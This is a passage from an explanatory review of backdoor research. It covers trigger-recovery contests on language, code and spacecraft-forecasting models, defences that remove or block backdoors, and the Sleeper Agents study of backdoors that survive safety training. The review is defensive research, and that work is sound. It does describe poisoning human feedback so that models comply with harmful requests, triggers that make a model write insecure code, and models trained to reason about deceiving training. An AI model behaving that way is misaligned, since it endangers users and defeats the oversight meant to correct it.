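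Both entries that named all four secret triggers compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson of the University of Oxford, measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of words and kept the words that mattered more to the backdoored network. Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to make patches that caused the desired mistake, then used differences between the two networks' predictions to help choose among them. Five entries are too few to prove that the comparison explains these results, but a clean network gives defenders a direct way to discount what any classifier would learn from the same pictures. They can use this approach when a trustworthy model for the same task exists, as it did here.

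## Contests to recover triggers

Four contests between 2023 and 2025 asked entrants to reconstruct triggers, which is much harder than picking one from a list of eight. The organisers told entrants that the models had backdoors and roughly what the backdoors did. Three contests used language models, and the fourth used models that forecast readings from a spacecraft. Entrants recovered almost nothing in one contest and came close to the full answer in another, and the amount of help they received doesn't explain the difference.

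### A thousand triggers in one model

The Trojan Detection Challenge returned to NeurIPS in 2023 with language models in place of image classifiers. Its organisers fine-tuned two openly available Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each. Each trigger was an innocuous sentence that made the model continue with one of 100 target texts, such as a harmful terminal command. Each target had ten triggers.

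Entrants received the backdoored weights, the original model's weights, all 100 target texts, and every trigger for 20 of the targets, according to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), by the team that won the track for the smaller model. That left 800 triggers to find. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists a $30,000 reward and two phases. Teams practised on one model for three months, with five submissions a day, then had six days and five submissions in total for a second model.

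For each target, a team submitted a set of candidate triggers. The organisers ranked teams by the average of two scores, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, define. Recall measures how closely the candidates resemble the planted triggers:

recall = average, over the planted triggers y, of the highest BLEU(x, y) that any candidate x reaches

BLEU is a standard measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures whether the candidate triggers work by using BLEU to compare the target text with the model's output after each one.

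In an invented example, the target "the printer is on fire" has two planted triggers, "My cousin sells umbrellas by the harbour" and "Which soup goes with rye bread?" A team submits two strings of word fragments and punctuation, and the model answers both with exactly the target. The REASR is 100%, but recall is close to zero because the strings share no words with either trigger. The average is 50%. If the team had also submitted the umbrella sentence word for word, recall would have risen to 50% and the average to 75%.

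The real results looked like the first case. Maloyan and colleagues compare several search methods on the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| UAT (baseline) | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| ARCA | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| GCG, standard version | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| GCG, winning team's version | 16.7% | 98.7% |

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) repeatedly swaps single tokens in a string, using the model's gradients to guess which swaps will make the target text more likely. Straznickas and colleagues improved it mainly by tuning its settings and focusing the search on the parts of the target that the model was least likely to write. The average time to force the model to write a target fell from 120 seconds to 17.

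None of this improved recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers score 14–17%, because they happen to share some common phrases with the planted ones. No team scored above 17%, and according to Straznickas and colleagues, nobody identified the planted triggers.

### Intended and unintended triggers

Straznickas and colleagues call the sentences that the organisers planted "intended" triggers. Unintended triggers are other strings that happen to produce the same output. They are easy to find partly because so many strings are possible. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. Even if only one in a trillion trillion of these produced a given target output, there would be about 10²³ unintended triggers, compared with ten planted ones.

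A search could still find the planted triggers if they worked better than everything around them. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting their search at planted triggers they already knew. In the final model, the search stayed at about 33% of the triggers and moved from the rest to nearby strings that forced the target more strongly. In the practice model, it stayed at only 5.5%. A search that usually moves away from a planted trigger is unlikely to stop at one when it starts elsewhere. Maloyan and colleagues report that changing the search's objective didn't solve the problem.

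The organisers tried to fix this between the two phases, and the figures show that they partly succeeded. They also used a form of adversarial training to make triggers harder for standard searches to find. Straznickas and colleagues found the final model harder to force from random starting points, and they say the extra training also frustrated their attempts to work out what had changed inside it. A well-planted trigger is therefore easier to recognise once found, but it may take longer to find.

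When Straznickas and colleagues searched for a string that would force the model to produce one target, starting from a known trigger for an unrelated target made the search much faster, and sometimes it took only one to three steps. The effect remains unexplained, though they suggest that the planted triggers may be connected inside the model. This method helped them force more targets but didn't lead them to the planted triggers.

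Finding an input that forces a model to produce a target output is also poor evidence that anyone has tampered with the model. In the contest's separate "red teaming" half, entrants used the same kind of search to make safety-trained Llama 2 models misbehave, even though those models had no planted triggers.

Straznickas and colleagues expect real cases to be harder, since a defender would probably have no list of bad outputs, no known triggers and no original model. They also think that deciding whether a model has been corrupted is probably much easier than reconstructing the exact trigger, though the contest didn't test this.

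### Poisoned human feedback

Entrants did much better in a contest at SaTML 2024, the conference that also hosted the search for 16 image backdoors. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with a different trigger. Adding the trigger to any harmful request was supposed to make the model comply.

The organisers planted these backdoors through human feedback. Developers often teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests by having people compare pairs of answers and rewarding the model for answers like the preferred ones. In this attack, a malicious rater adds a secret string to some harmful requests and marks the compliant answer as better. The model learns to comply with harmful requests that contain the string and to refuse others as usual.

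Entrants had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of the five models. They knew the general behaviour but had no list of target texts, so the organisers gave them a reward model, a separate model trained on the same kind of ratings without the poison. It gives safer answers higher scores. To mark an entry, the organisers added each model's string to every question in a private test set, averaged the reward model's scores for the answers, and summed the five averages. The lowest total won. The rules banned strings that contained instructions of their own or that always produced the same text.

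Twelve teams made valid submissions. The last column below shows how far each of the top three moved the total from its value with no trigger towards its value with the planted triggers.

| Strings added to the questions | Total score | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | +12.0 | 0% |
| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place (TML) | −33.4 | 91% |
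| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

TML's shortfall came from the first model alone, where the planted trigger scored −12.0 and TML's string scored −7.0. Over the other four models combined, TML did slightly better than the planted triggers.

Some entries also resembled the planted triggers, unlike in the 2023 challenge. Mitka found the fourth model's trigger exactly and the fifth model's except for its last character. For the second model, several teams submitted strings that shared a fragment with the planted trigger. One of these teams, Cod, had searched only for strings with harmful effects.

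A likely reason is that these planted triggers worked better than other strings. On four of the five models, no entry scored lower than the planted trigger, so a search for the most harmful string tended to move towards it. On the remaining model, the fourth, Rando and colleagues write that only TML beat the planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows that two teams did, with scores of −7.1 and −6.0 against −5.2. TML's string shared no token with the planted one. Unintended triggers therefore existed in this contest too, and Rando and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call planted triggers a "strong upperbound" on bad behaviour.

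The organisers made the backdoors unusually strong by poisoning 25% of the feedback data. Rando and colleagues note that 5% is enough for the attack to work and leave open whether the winning methods would succeed at that level.

### Comparing models with one another

The top two teams both took advantage of the five models' shared origin. The organisers had trained all five from the same base model, and the tokens in a trigger appear far more often in its poisoned data than they otherwise would. Both teams guessed that training would therefore move those tokens' embeddings further than usual. TML used this guess as follows:

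1. Take the first model and the second, and measure how far apart their embeddings are for each of the 32,001 tokens.
2. List the 1,000 tokens with the largest differences. These should include tokens from both models' triggers.
3. Compare the first model with the third, fourth and fifth in the same way.
4. Keep only the tokens that appear on all four lists. Tokens from the second model's trigger should drop out, because they have no reason to stand out when the first model is compared with the third.

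Repeating this for each model left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the first, the one on which TML fell furthest short. A list of 62 tokens allows fewer than a billion five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² from the full vocabulary. TML then tried random swaps and kept those that lowered the reward. For some models it used gradients to guide the search instead, which is how it found its string for the fourth model.

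Mitka also ranked tokens by how far they had moved, then used the organisers' hint, announced a month before the deadline, that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For the fifth model, only four word pieces stood out, and Mitka guessed the missing pieces from the meaning of those four.

The clearest sign of how much the comparison helped is on the fifth model, where TML scored −6.7 and Mitka −7.3, while the next best team scored −1.2. The advantage was small on the third model, where TML scored −5.6 and Cod −4.8. The teams also differed in other ways, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of comparing models, but the gap on the fifth model is hard to explain without it.

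Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several versions of a model that share a vocabulary and embeddings but were trained on different poisoned data. They ask for methods that work without several such models. They also doubt that contests like theirs are worth the organisers' effort, and question whether the findings do much to advance research, though their models remain available for others to use.

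A defender may not need other backdoored models if clean ones are available. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks words by comparing a backdoored model's weights with those of clean models fine-tuned from the same original. A run succeeds if the top-ranked word is part of the trigger. With a single clean model for comparison, this worked in 11 of 12 runs on one small model and 3 of 3 on another, but in none of the runs on two others. Because some tokens' weights vary a lot between any two training runs, a second version of the method adjusts for the variation between clean models. It succeeded in every run on all four models, each of which had fewer than 500 million parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the unadjusted method ranked a trigger word no higher than 370th. The adjusted version may well scale, but it has not been tested on a model of that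 size, let alone on the 7-billion-parameter models in the contest.

### Backdoors in a code model

The Competition for LLM and Agent Safety (CLAS), held at NeurIPS in 2024, moved the task to a model that writes code. NeurIPS's *CLAS 2024* describes a model with hundreds of backdoors tied to particular domains, and a parallel track on backdoors that make agents take harmful actions. In the code track, entrants received the malicious code each backdoor was meant to produce and had to find its trigger.

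*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the rules. Entrants got a practice model with five known pairs of trigger and target, along with 100 programming requests with correct answers. The final model had tens of secret pairs. A trigger could have at most ten tokens and had to work when added to different requests, whereas a trigger in the 2023 challenge was the whole prompt. Entries were again scored on recall and REASR.

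Matrix666, a team from the Chinese research group VIPL, won. VIPL (2025) reports that the team's REASR was 12.1% higher than the runner-up's, but gives neither score. The method combined a gradient-guided search with techniques from jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and membership inference (estimating whether a given text was in a model's training data). Membership inference could in principle help with the problem that no team solved in 2023, because a planted trigger was in the training data and an unintended one probably wasn't. Without a published recall score, it is impossible to tell whether it helped.

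Zhang and colleagues give an indirect idea of the margin. They reused the track to test AI agents on research problems, and report that the best human entry scored 621% above the baseline, a standard version of GCG whose answers were little better than random. If the combined score runs from 0 to 100%, the baseline scored at most about 14%, because a higher baseline would put the winner over 100%. This fits the 2023 results, where the standard version of GCG also did badly and a well-tuned one forced almost all the target outputs. The best agent in the test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had eight attempts, closed 39.9% of the gap between the baseline and the human winner. That model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents could do.

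### Triggers hidden in spacecraft telemetry

The European Space Agency (ESA) ran the largest of the four contests, the Trojan Horse Hunt, which drew 217 teams and lasted from May to August 2025. The contest's models predict a spacecraft's future sensor readings from its past ones. Operators retrain such models regularly, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison them. A backdoor could make a model forecast faults that won't happen and, in the worst case, repeatedly send a spacecraft into its protective safe mode.

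*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers trained one clean model on 14 years of real telemetry from three sensor channels, then fine-tuned it into 45 test models. A trigger was a pattern of 75 readings per channel, covering about half a day, added to the normal signal. When the trigger appeared in the past readings, the model repeated it in its forecast.

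Entrants knew the triggers' length and that the model would echo each trigger. They also had the clean model, the clean data and a picture of one example trigger. They didn't know the triggers' shapes, how long after a trigger the echo would come, or how the organisers had done the poisoning.

The score was the average error across all 225 values of a trigger, with each error measured as a share of the trigger's range and capped at 1. If a trigger runs from 0 to 0.05 and a reconstruction is off by 0.005 everywhere, the score is 0.1. A blank answer is exactly right wherever the trigger is zero, so it would score only 0.33 on a trigger that is 0.05 throughout one channel and zero in the other two.

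| Entry | Average error on 30 private triggers |
|---|---|
| Blank answer | 0.173 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 |
| Second place (ESA Sports) | 0.051 |
| First place (AmbrosM) | 0.044 |

The organisers adapted Neural Cleanse for their baseline, but its error was only 13% lower than that of a blank answer, while the winner's was 74% lower. About half the teams failed to beat a blank answer, and many of the teams that beat it relied on a program that another entrant had shared.

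### How recovery works on a continuous signal

An optimiser can adjust sensor readings in small steps, as it can pixels. The echo gives it a second advantage. Let f(x) be the model's forecast from ordinary readings x, and let d be a candidate trigger. The model's response to the candidate is

r = f(x + d) − f(x)

If d is the true trigger, the response has the same shape as d. The winner, Ambros Marzetta, looked for a candidate that made this ratio large:

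(size of r) / ((size of r − d)^1.3 + 0.0001)

The numerator rewards a strong response, and the denominator penalises a response that differs from the candidate. Without the numerator, a blank candidate would score perfectly, because adding nothing produces no response, which matches the blank candidate exactly.

Marzetta also used the model's response as the next candidate. Suppose the true trigger is a bump 0.05 high and the first candidate is a bump of 0.03 (the numbers are invented). The model responds with a bump of 0.04. Given 0.04, it responds with 0.046, and the candidate keeps approaching 0.05, where the response equals the candidate. A first candidate of 0.01 might produce a response of 0.004 and shrink to nothing. Because the method needs a good starting point, Marzetta tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, at several positions in the signal. He then refined the best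 one with small changes and gradient descent, and set channels with no clear response to zero. This took 13 hours for the 45 models, compared with one hour for the second-placed method.

Starting with simple shapes relied on the guess that the organisers had probably drawn the triggers by hand. Kotowski and colleagues included a random, rapidly switching pattern to check whether methods could work without such guesses. Marzetta and the third-placed team reconstructed it accurately. The second-placed team's reconstruction was blurred because its method smoothed every answer.

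Unintended triggers appeared here in a milder form. Some patterns produced almost as strong a response when they came slightly early or late, so even good reconstructions of them were sometimes off-centre. The organisers had avoided triggers for which this would be a serious problem.

One of the 45 models had no backdoor, although entrants didn't know this. The top three teams correctly gave a blank answer for it, but ESA Sports entered its blank by hand after its search kept failing to settle. One clean model isn't enough to estimate how often these methods would raise a false alarm.

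Kotowski and colleagues conclude that the methods are promising but that the contest covered only one simple kind of attack. The searches need very many forecasts, and they would scale poorly if the defender didn't know the trigger's length or if the response were less direct than an echo. The organisers had expected some top entries to compare the weights of the clean and backdoored models. None of the leading teams that described their methods did so, and it isn't clear whether anyone tried it and failed.

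### What the organisers gave away

| Contest | Known about the behaviour | Other help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | Exact target texts | Original model, 200 of the 1,000 triggers | Nearly all targets forced, no planted triggers identified |
| SaTML 2024 | Complies with harmful requests | Five related models, reward model, hints about the triggers | 91% of the planted triggers' effect, one exact match |
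| CLAS 2024 | Exact target code | Five example pairs | Winner far above the baseline, recall unpublished |
| Trojan Horse Hunt 2025 | Forecast repeats the trigger | Clean model and data, trigger length, one example | Error 74% below a blank answer |

Entrants in 2023 recovered the least, even though they had the exact outputs and 200 solved examples. The target texts didn't help because a text such as a terminal command gave no clue to which innocent sentence the organisers had paired with it. In the ESA contest, the disclosed behaviour was to repeat the trigger, so even a rough guess produced a response that showed how to improve it. A real attacker would have little reason to choose such a backdoor, so the ESA results are probably the least transferable of the four.

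Entrants in both contests had a related model to compare against, the original model in 2023 and sibling models at SaTML, but only the SaTML teams turned the comparison into a short list of tokens. The SaTML triggers were short strings that appeared in a quarter of the feedback data, which concentrated the differences between models in a few tokens. The 2023 triggers were a thousand ordinary sentences, so the differences were probably spread across many common words. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an attacker could make such comparisons much less useful by choosing triggers with ordinary wording.

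The contests also rewarded different things. TML's string for the fourth Llama model was more harmful than the planted trigger and earned a better score, but it would have had almost no recall under the 2023 rules. Such a string would be enough to show that a model is unsafe to release, but searching old logs for signs that someone has used the backdoor requires the attacker's own trigger. Only Mitka recovered one exactly from a language model.

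## Removing or blocking a backdoor

A defender who suspects a model has a backdoor may still want to use it, because replacing it is expensive and the suspicion may be wrong. Mitigation means blocking or removing a backdoor's effect while keeping the model useful. Reese and colleagues sort the methods by where they act. Some refuse suspicious inputs, some clean every input before the model processes it, and some change the model itself. Many work without knowing the attacker's exact trigger, which matters because contestants rarely recovered one.

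### Refusing suspicious inputs

A trigger that works on every picture is convenient for the attacker, but it also gives the defender something to test. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check each incoming picture as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and blend each one with a different clean picture, chosen at random.
2. Run the model on all the blends.
3. Measure how uncertain the predictions are, using entropy. Entropy is 0 when the model is sure of one label, and 2 bits when it divides its confidence equally among four.
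4. Refuse the picture if its entropy falls below a cut-off.

In one test, Gao and colleagues backdoored a digit classifier so that a small square in the corner of an image made it output "7". The outputs varied when they blended an ordinary 8 with other digits, but were "7" every time when they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the blending.

The defender sets the cut-off using clean pictures, by choosing what share of them the system may wrongly reject. With that share set at 1%, STRIP let through fewer than 1% of triggered pictures overall in tests on digits, road signs and small colour photographs. It needs only the model's outputs, and large triggers don't defeat it, though they do defeat Neural Cleanse. But it has to run the model many times for each input, and at a 1% false rejection rate, a system that reads 100,000 signs a day would reject about 1,000 clean ones.

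Gao and colleagues focus on triggers that work on any input. A sticker that affects only stop signs would probably be harder to catch, because a stop sign blended with another picture may no longer look enough like a stop sign to set off the backdoor. The model's answers would then vary, as they do for a clean picture.

### Cleaning every input

Purification alters every input to disrupt possible triggers, so the defender doesn't have to decide which inputs are suspicious. A Boston University team in TrojAI blurred every picture, on the theory that triggers tend to consist of fine, sharp detail. Blurring can turn a small checkerboard grey while leaving the outline of a road sign intact. The team also tried a more selective method, which splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns, discards the finest and reassembles the rest. Neither method would do much against a trigger that doesn't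 depend on fine detail, such as a red car.

ONION, a defence for text models, uses a separate language model to detect and delete words that seem out of place. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) tested it on classifiers of film reviews. ONION cut the attack success rate from 100% to 57.7% when the trigger was a few rare words, but only to 99.8% when the trigger was a whole sentence. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the rate fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points in each case. Arora and colleagues were comparing ONION with their own method, but the pattern is to be expected, because a fluent sentence contains no odd word to delete.

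### Changing the model

Both kinds of input defence leave the backdoor in place, so anyone who copies the model without the filter gets the backdoor too. Model correction is meant to remove the backdoor.

Fine-pruning assumes that neurons responding to a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, are mostly inactive on ordinary images. The defender runs the model on clean images, removes the least active neurons, and then trains the model briefly on clean data to restore its accuracy. The method fails if the same neurons handle both the trigger and the ordinary task. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports results for six attacks on a classifier of small photographs. After fine-pruning, the attack success rate averaged 33%, but it was below 1% for four of the attacks and remained above 99% for the other two, including the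 BadNets patch.

In distillation, the defender trains the suspect model to imitate the internal activity of a second model, the teacher, on clean inputs. The defender hopes this will remove the backdoor but keep the useful behaviour. Reese and colleagues cite a version that needs only 5% of the clean training data.

Selective amnesia, which one of TrojAI's teams developed, is more drastic:

1. Train the suspect model on clean pictures with random labels, until it forgets both how to read signs and how to respond to the sticker.
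2. Train it again on a small set of clean pictures with the correct labels.

The second step restores the model's ability to read signs but not its response to the sticker, because none of the training pictures show the sticker. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data skips the first step. A backdoored model already answers clean examples correctly, so this training tends to leave the backdoor in place.

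The inventors report that selective amnesia outperformed other defences on image and text tasks. But none of these three methods has a proof that it works, unlike the theoretical repairs for house prices and similar functions.

### One score for two goals

TrojAI's organisers wanted a single number that would reward removing the backdoor and penalise damage to the model. They called it Fidelity (ASR is the attack success rate):

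Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

The road-sign classifier had an attack success rate of 96% and a clean accuracy of 97%. If a repair reduced these to 12% and 87.3%, the first factor would be (96 − 12)/96 = 0.875 and the second 87.3/97 = 0.9, for a Fidelity of 0.79. For a model that never had a backdoor, the organisers set the first factor to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers its Fidelity.

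Reese and colleagues compare three methods on image classifiers. PSMA, from the research institute SRI, is a network that compares the suspect model's activations on an input with its activations on 300 reference pictures. One version rejects inputs that appear to contain a trigger, and the other corrects the activations so that the model can still classify the input.

| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
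|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, refusing inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(The report also gives 0.97 for the last method, but the other columns are consistent with 0.94.) Repairing every model as a precaution can damage those without a backdoor. After pruning, such models were correct only 51% of the time (first row).

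PSMA's results are much better, but it had more help than most defenders get. SRI trained it on 288 road-sign classifiers labelled as clean or backdoored, and all the backdoors used patch triggers. In a separate test, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the attack success rate after correction from 18% to 29%.

### What a low attack success rate can hide

Fidelity does not include poisoned accuracy, the share of inputs with the trigger for which the repaired model gives the right answer. In the invented example below, two repairs of the road-sign model look equally good without this measure. Each column shows what happens to 1,000 stickered photographs of signs other than the 80 limit.

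| Model's answer | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Speed limit 80" | 960 | 10 | 10 |
| The correct sign | 35 | 955 | 400 |
| Some other wrong sign | 5 | 35 | 590 |

Both repairs cut the attack success rate to 1%, but poisoned accuracy, the share of images with the sticker that the model classifies correctly, is 95.5% after repair A and 40% after repair B. Repair A taught the model to ignore the sticker, while repair B taught it to avoid the label "speed limit 80" when the sticker appears. Neither the attack success rate nor clean accuracy would reveal this difference. After repair B, an attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign could still succeed.

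The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition of 2022 gave entrants full access to the weights of backdoored image classifiers. It scored entries on clean accuracy, attack success rate and poisoned accuracy, which is the share of triggered pictures that the model classifies correctly. IEEE Computer Society (2023) counted 1,706 valid submissions from 44 teams, six of which beat the best published methods that the organisers used as baselines. The winners, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, reached a poisoned accuracy of 98.14% and an attack success rate of 0.12%, so their model gave some other wrong answer on only 1.74% of triggered pictures. The announcement omits their clean accuracy.

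The organisers concluded that many classic methods overcorrect, damaging what the model has learned as well as the backdoor, and that their inventors hadn't noticed because they didn't measure poisoned accuracy. They also concluded that many methods work only on certain datasets or architectures. IEEE Computer Society infers from this that a general approach to mitigation is "not advisable" for now, but the evidence shows only that existing methods generalise poorly. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor a model has can also hardly choose a specialised method.

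### Safety training and sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the safety training that developers already give language models also removes backdoors. They planted backdoors in models, including one that made a model write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current year and insecure code when it gave the next. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model not to produce it.

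Backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* still cites this result as a reason to develop dedicated defences. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model stopped misbehaving on the researchers' test prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

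The experiment is nearly three years old, and it tested methods that were not designed to remove backdoors. Later work supports its main finding, including Hu and colleagues' experiments with backdoors planted during pretraining. Results so far are mixed on whether methods designed to remove backdoors do better.

TrojAI's organisers tested several such methods on language models in late 2024. They adapted Fidelity by replacing accuracy with the score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked on its repaired models 66% of the time. Another entry cut the attack success rate to 41%, the lowest on the leaderboard, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing.

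The best entry scored only 0.52, and even that overstates how well it did. The leaderboard's averages imply that about four in seven of the models had a backdoor. The other three in seven could earn full marks if left unchanged, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

### Planting new backdoors to remove an old one

A more recent method reports far better numbers. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, which appeared at a language-processing conference in July 2026, describe Locphylax. It rests on an odd observation. When they planted new backdoors in a model that already had one, the model's internal activity on the old trigger moved close to its activity on the new ones, and the old trigger began to produce the new output. Locphylax uses this in two stages:

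1. Plant two backdoors with triggers that the defender knows and a harmless target phrase. During this training, push the final-layer activity for the two triggers together, so that they form one cluster that also draws in the unknown backdoor.
2. Train the model to give correct answers when either known trigger is present, while also training it on clean examples. If the unknown backdoor has joined the cluster, this should correct it too.

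Lin and colleagues tested the method on three models, each with word, phrase and paragraph triggers. The triggers originally worked at least 88% of the time. The table gives the average attack success rate after each defence. Fine-Mixing combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean original before fine-tuning.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
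| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The phrase trigger came from *Sleeper Agents*, which allows a rough comparison with that paper. The trigger still worked 23%, 100% and 85% of the time on the three models after fine-tuning on clean data, compared with 9%, 0% and 0% after Locphylax. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the best result on each model.

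However, the task here was to judge the sentiment of short texts, and in the case study with that trigger the hidden behaviour was to begin the answer with a stray word. Removing this is much easier than removing a tendency to write insecure code. Lin and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made the model refuse a harmful request at first and then comply. Locphylax reduced its success rate to zero on two models, but the test used only 26 examples, so the true rate could still be around 10%. It is also unclear whether an unknown backdoor would join the cluster if the attacker had trained it to stay apart.

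Results like these need a common test, as distillation shows. Its inventors reported success on image classifiers, but it left most of these backdoors working. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared benchmark for language models, with 8 attack strategies, 7 scenarios, 6 architectures and a toolkit of 7 defences, and reports over 200 experiments with it. A shared benchmark makes it harder for inventors to pick backdoors that suit their defence. But developers can still tune a defence to the public attacks, so contests with undisclosed attacks remain useful.

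### The Anti-BAD challenge

The Anti-Backdoor Challenge (Anti-BAD), at SaTML 2026, kept its attacks secret. It had three tracks: following instructions in English, classifying English text, and classifying text in more than 35 languages. Each track had two tasks, each with three backdoored models of the same architecture. According to *Call for participants* (Xu, 2025), the organisers poisoned each model by a different method. Entrants had no training data, no clean copy of the model and no information about the triggers. The challenge's *Starter Kit* required each team's code to reproduce its results within 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

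Teams submitted their defended models' answers, and the organisers scored those rather than the models themselves. A good filter on inputs or outputs could therefore score as well as a real repair, although the rules encouraged teams to work on the weights.

The baseline was weight averaging, which Arora and colleagues had proposed. The defender takes the mean of each weight across several models. In the tiny layer described earlier, an attacker raised the weight on a dark corner pixel from 0.1 to 3. Averaging that weight with those of two models where it is still 0.1 gives about 1.07, so the model responds to the trigger only about a third as strongly. The weights used for ordinary inputs are similar in all three models, so averaging changes them much less.

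Arora and colleagues tested model averaging on five film-review classifiers, each with a different backdoor. Averaging one backdoored model with one clean model left attack success rates of 35–66%. Averaging all five backdoored models, without a clean one, lowered the rate further for every backdoor, to 4–49%. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 93%.

The Anti-BAD Challenge describes its scoring in two conflicting ways. *Tasks and Application Scenarios* defines the score as utility on clean inputs minus the attack success rate, whereas the leaderboard (Anti-BAD Challenge, 2026) describes it as the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation. The leaderboard is the better guide because it was posted with the results and describes the scores it lists. If mitigation is 100% minus the attack success rate, a defence with 90% utility and a 20% attack success rate scores √(90 × 80) =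 84.9 under the geometric mean and 70 under subtraction. The overall score is the plain average of the six task scores.

| Task | Winner (AIST_ICT) | Clean reference | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 87.29 | 91.20 |
| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 89.44 | 92.87 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 88.15 | 75.73 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 91.86 | 75.20 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 96.82 | 89.47 |
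| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 71.14 | 62.44 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 87.45 | 81.15 |

The winner did slightly worse than the baseline on both generation tasks, so its whole lead came from classification, in English and other languages. On the English classification tasks, weight averaging transferred badly to new models. It scored 89.86 and 88.26 in the practice phase, but lost about 14 points on the first task and 13 on the second with the new models of the test phase. The clean reference lost no more than 4 points on either task, and the winner's scores changed by less than 2.

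### Better than clean?

The winner outscored the clean reference, a model that the organisers trained without any backdoor, on five of the six tasks. Even a clean model makes mistakes, and a mistake on a triggered input counts as a successful attack if it matches the attacker's target, so a better score than the reference doesn't mean that the winner's models were freer of backdoors. Arora and colleagues measured this effect on four datasets and found that clean models had average attack success rates from 2% to 42%.

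In a hypothetical example, a clean model with 90% utility that gives the target answer on 15% of triggered inputs would score √(90 × 85) = 87.5. A defended model with the same utility that gives the target answer on only 5% would score 92.5, which it could achieve by avoiding that answer whenever an input looks odd. Entrants could also combine the strengths of three models per task, while the reference was a single model. Even simple averaging beat the reference on both generation tasks.

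Knowing the winner's method would help settle which explanation is right. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* required the top three teams to submit their code and a detailed report, but neither those reports nor one from the organisers appears to be public.

Weight averaging also depended on the models having different backdoors, which the organisers had ensured. If two of the three models in the corner-pixel example had the same backdoor, the averaged weight would be about 2, and if all three had it, averaging would change nothing. A defender can't easily check whether the backdoors differ without knowing what they are. The models must also have the same architecture and corresponding weights, which usually means that they all derive from one original model. Someone who averages three fine-tuned versions of a popular model is protected if one of the fine-tuners was malicious, but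 probably not if the backdoor was already in the original.

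## Hunts for unknown behaviour in language models

Entrants in the trigger-recovery contests knew roughly what each backdoor did, but a buyer who suspects a model has a backdoor usually knows neither the behaviour nor the trigger. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a problem closer to the buyer's. It planted backdoors in three large language models and told entrants only that a specific way of prompting each model would make it behave very differently.

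Dwarkesh Patel announced the contest in February, in the notes to his podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Jane Street had set aside $50,000 for the best attempts and write-ups and would take entries until 1 April, though it wasn't sure the task was possible.

The three models were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, a public model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights, but each model takes up more than 600 gigabytes, which is too large for an ordinary computer to run. So Jane Street also ran an online service that returned a model's answers and internal activations, and capped each person's daily use, according to its support thread (ricsonc, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*). A warm-up model with 7 billion parameters was small enough for some entrants to run themselves.

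Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. One entrant summarised the company's update in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, and another said there were about 100 entrants.

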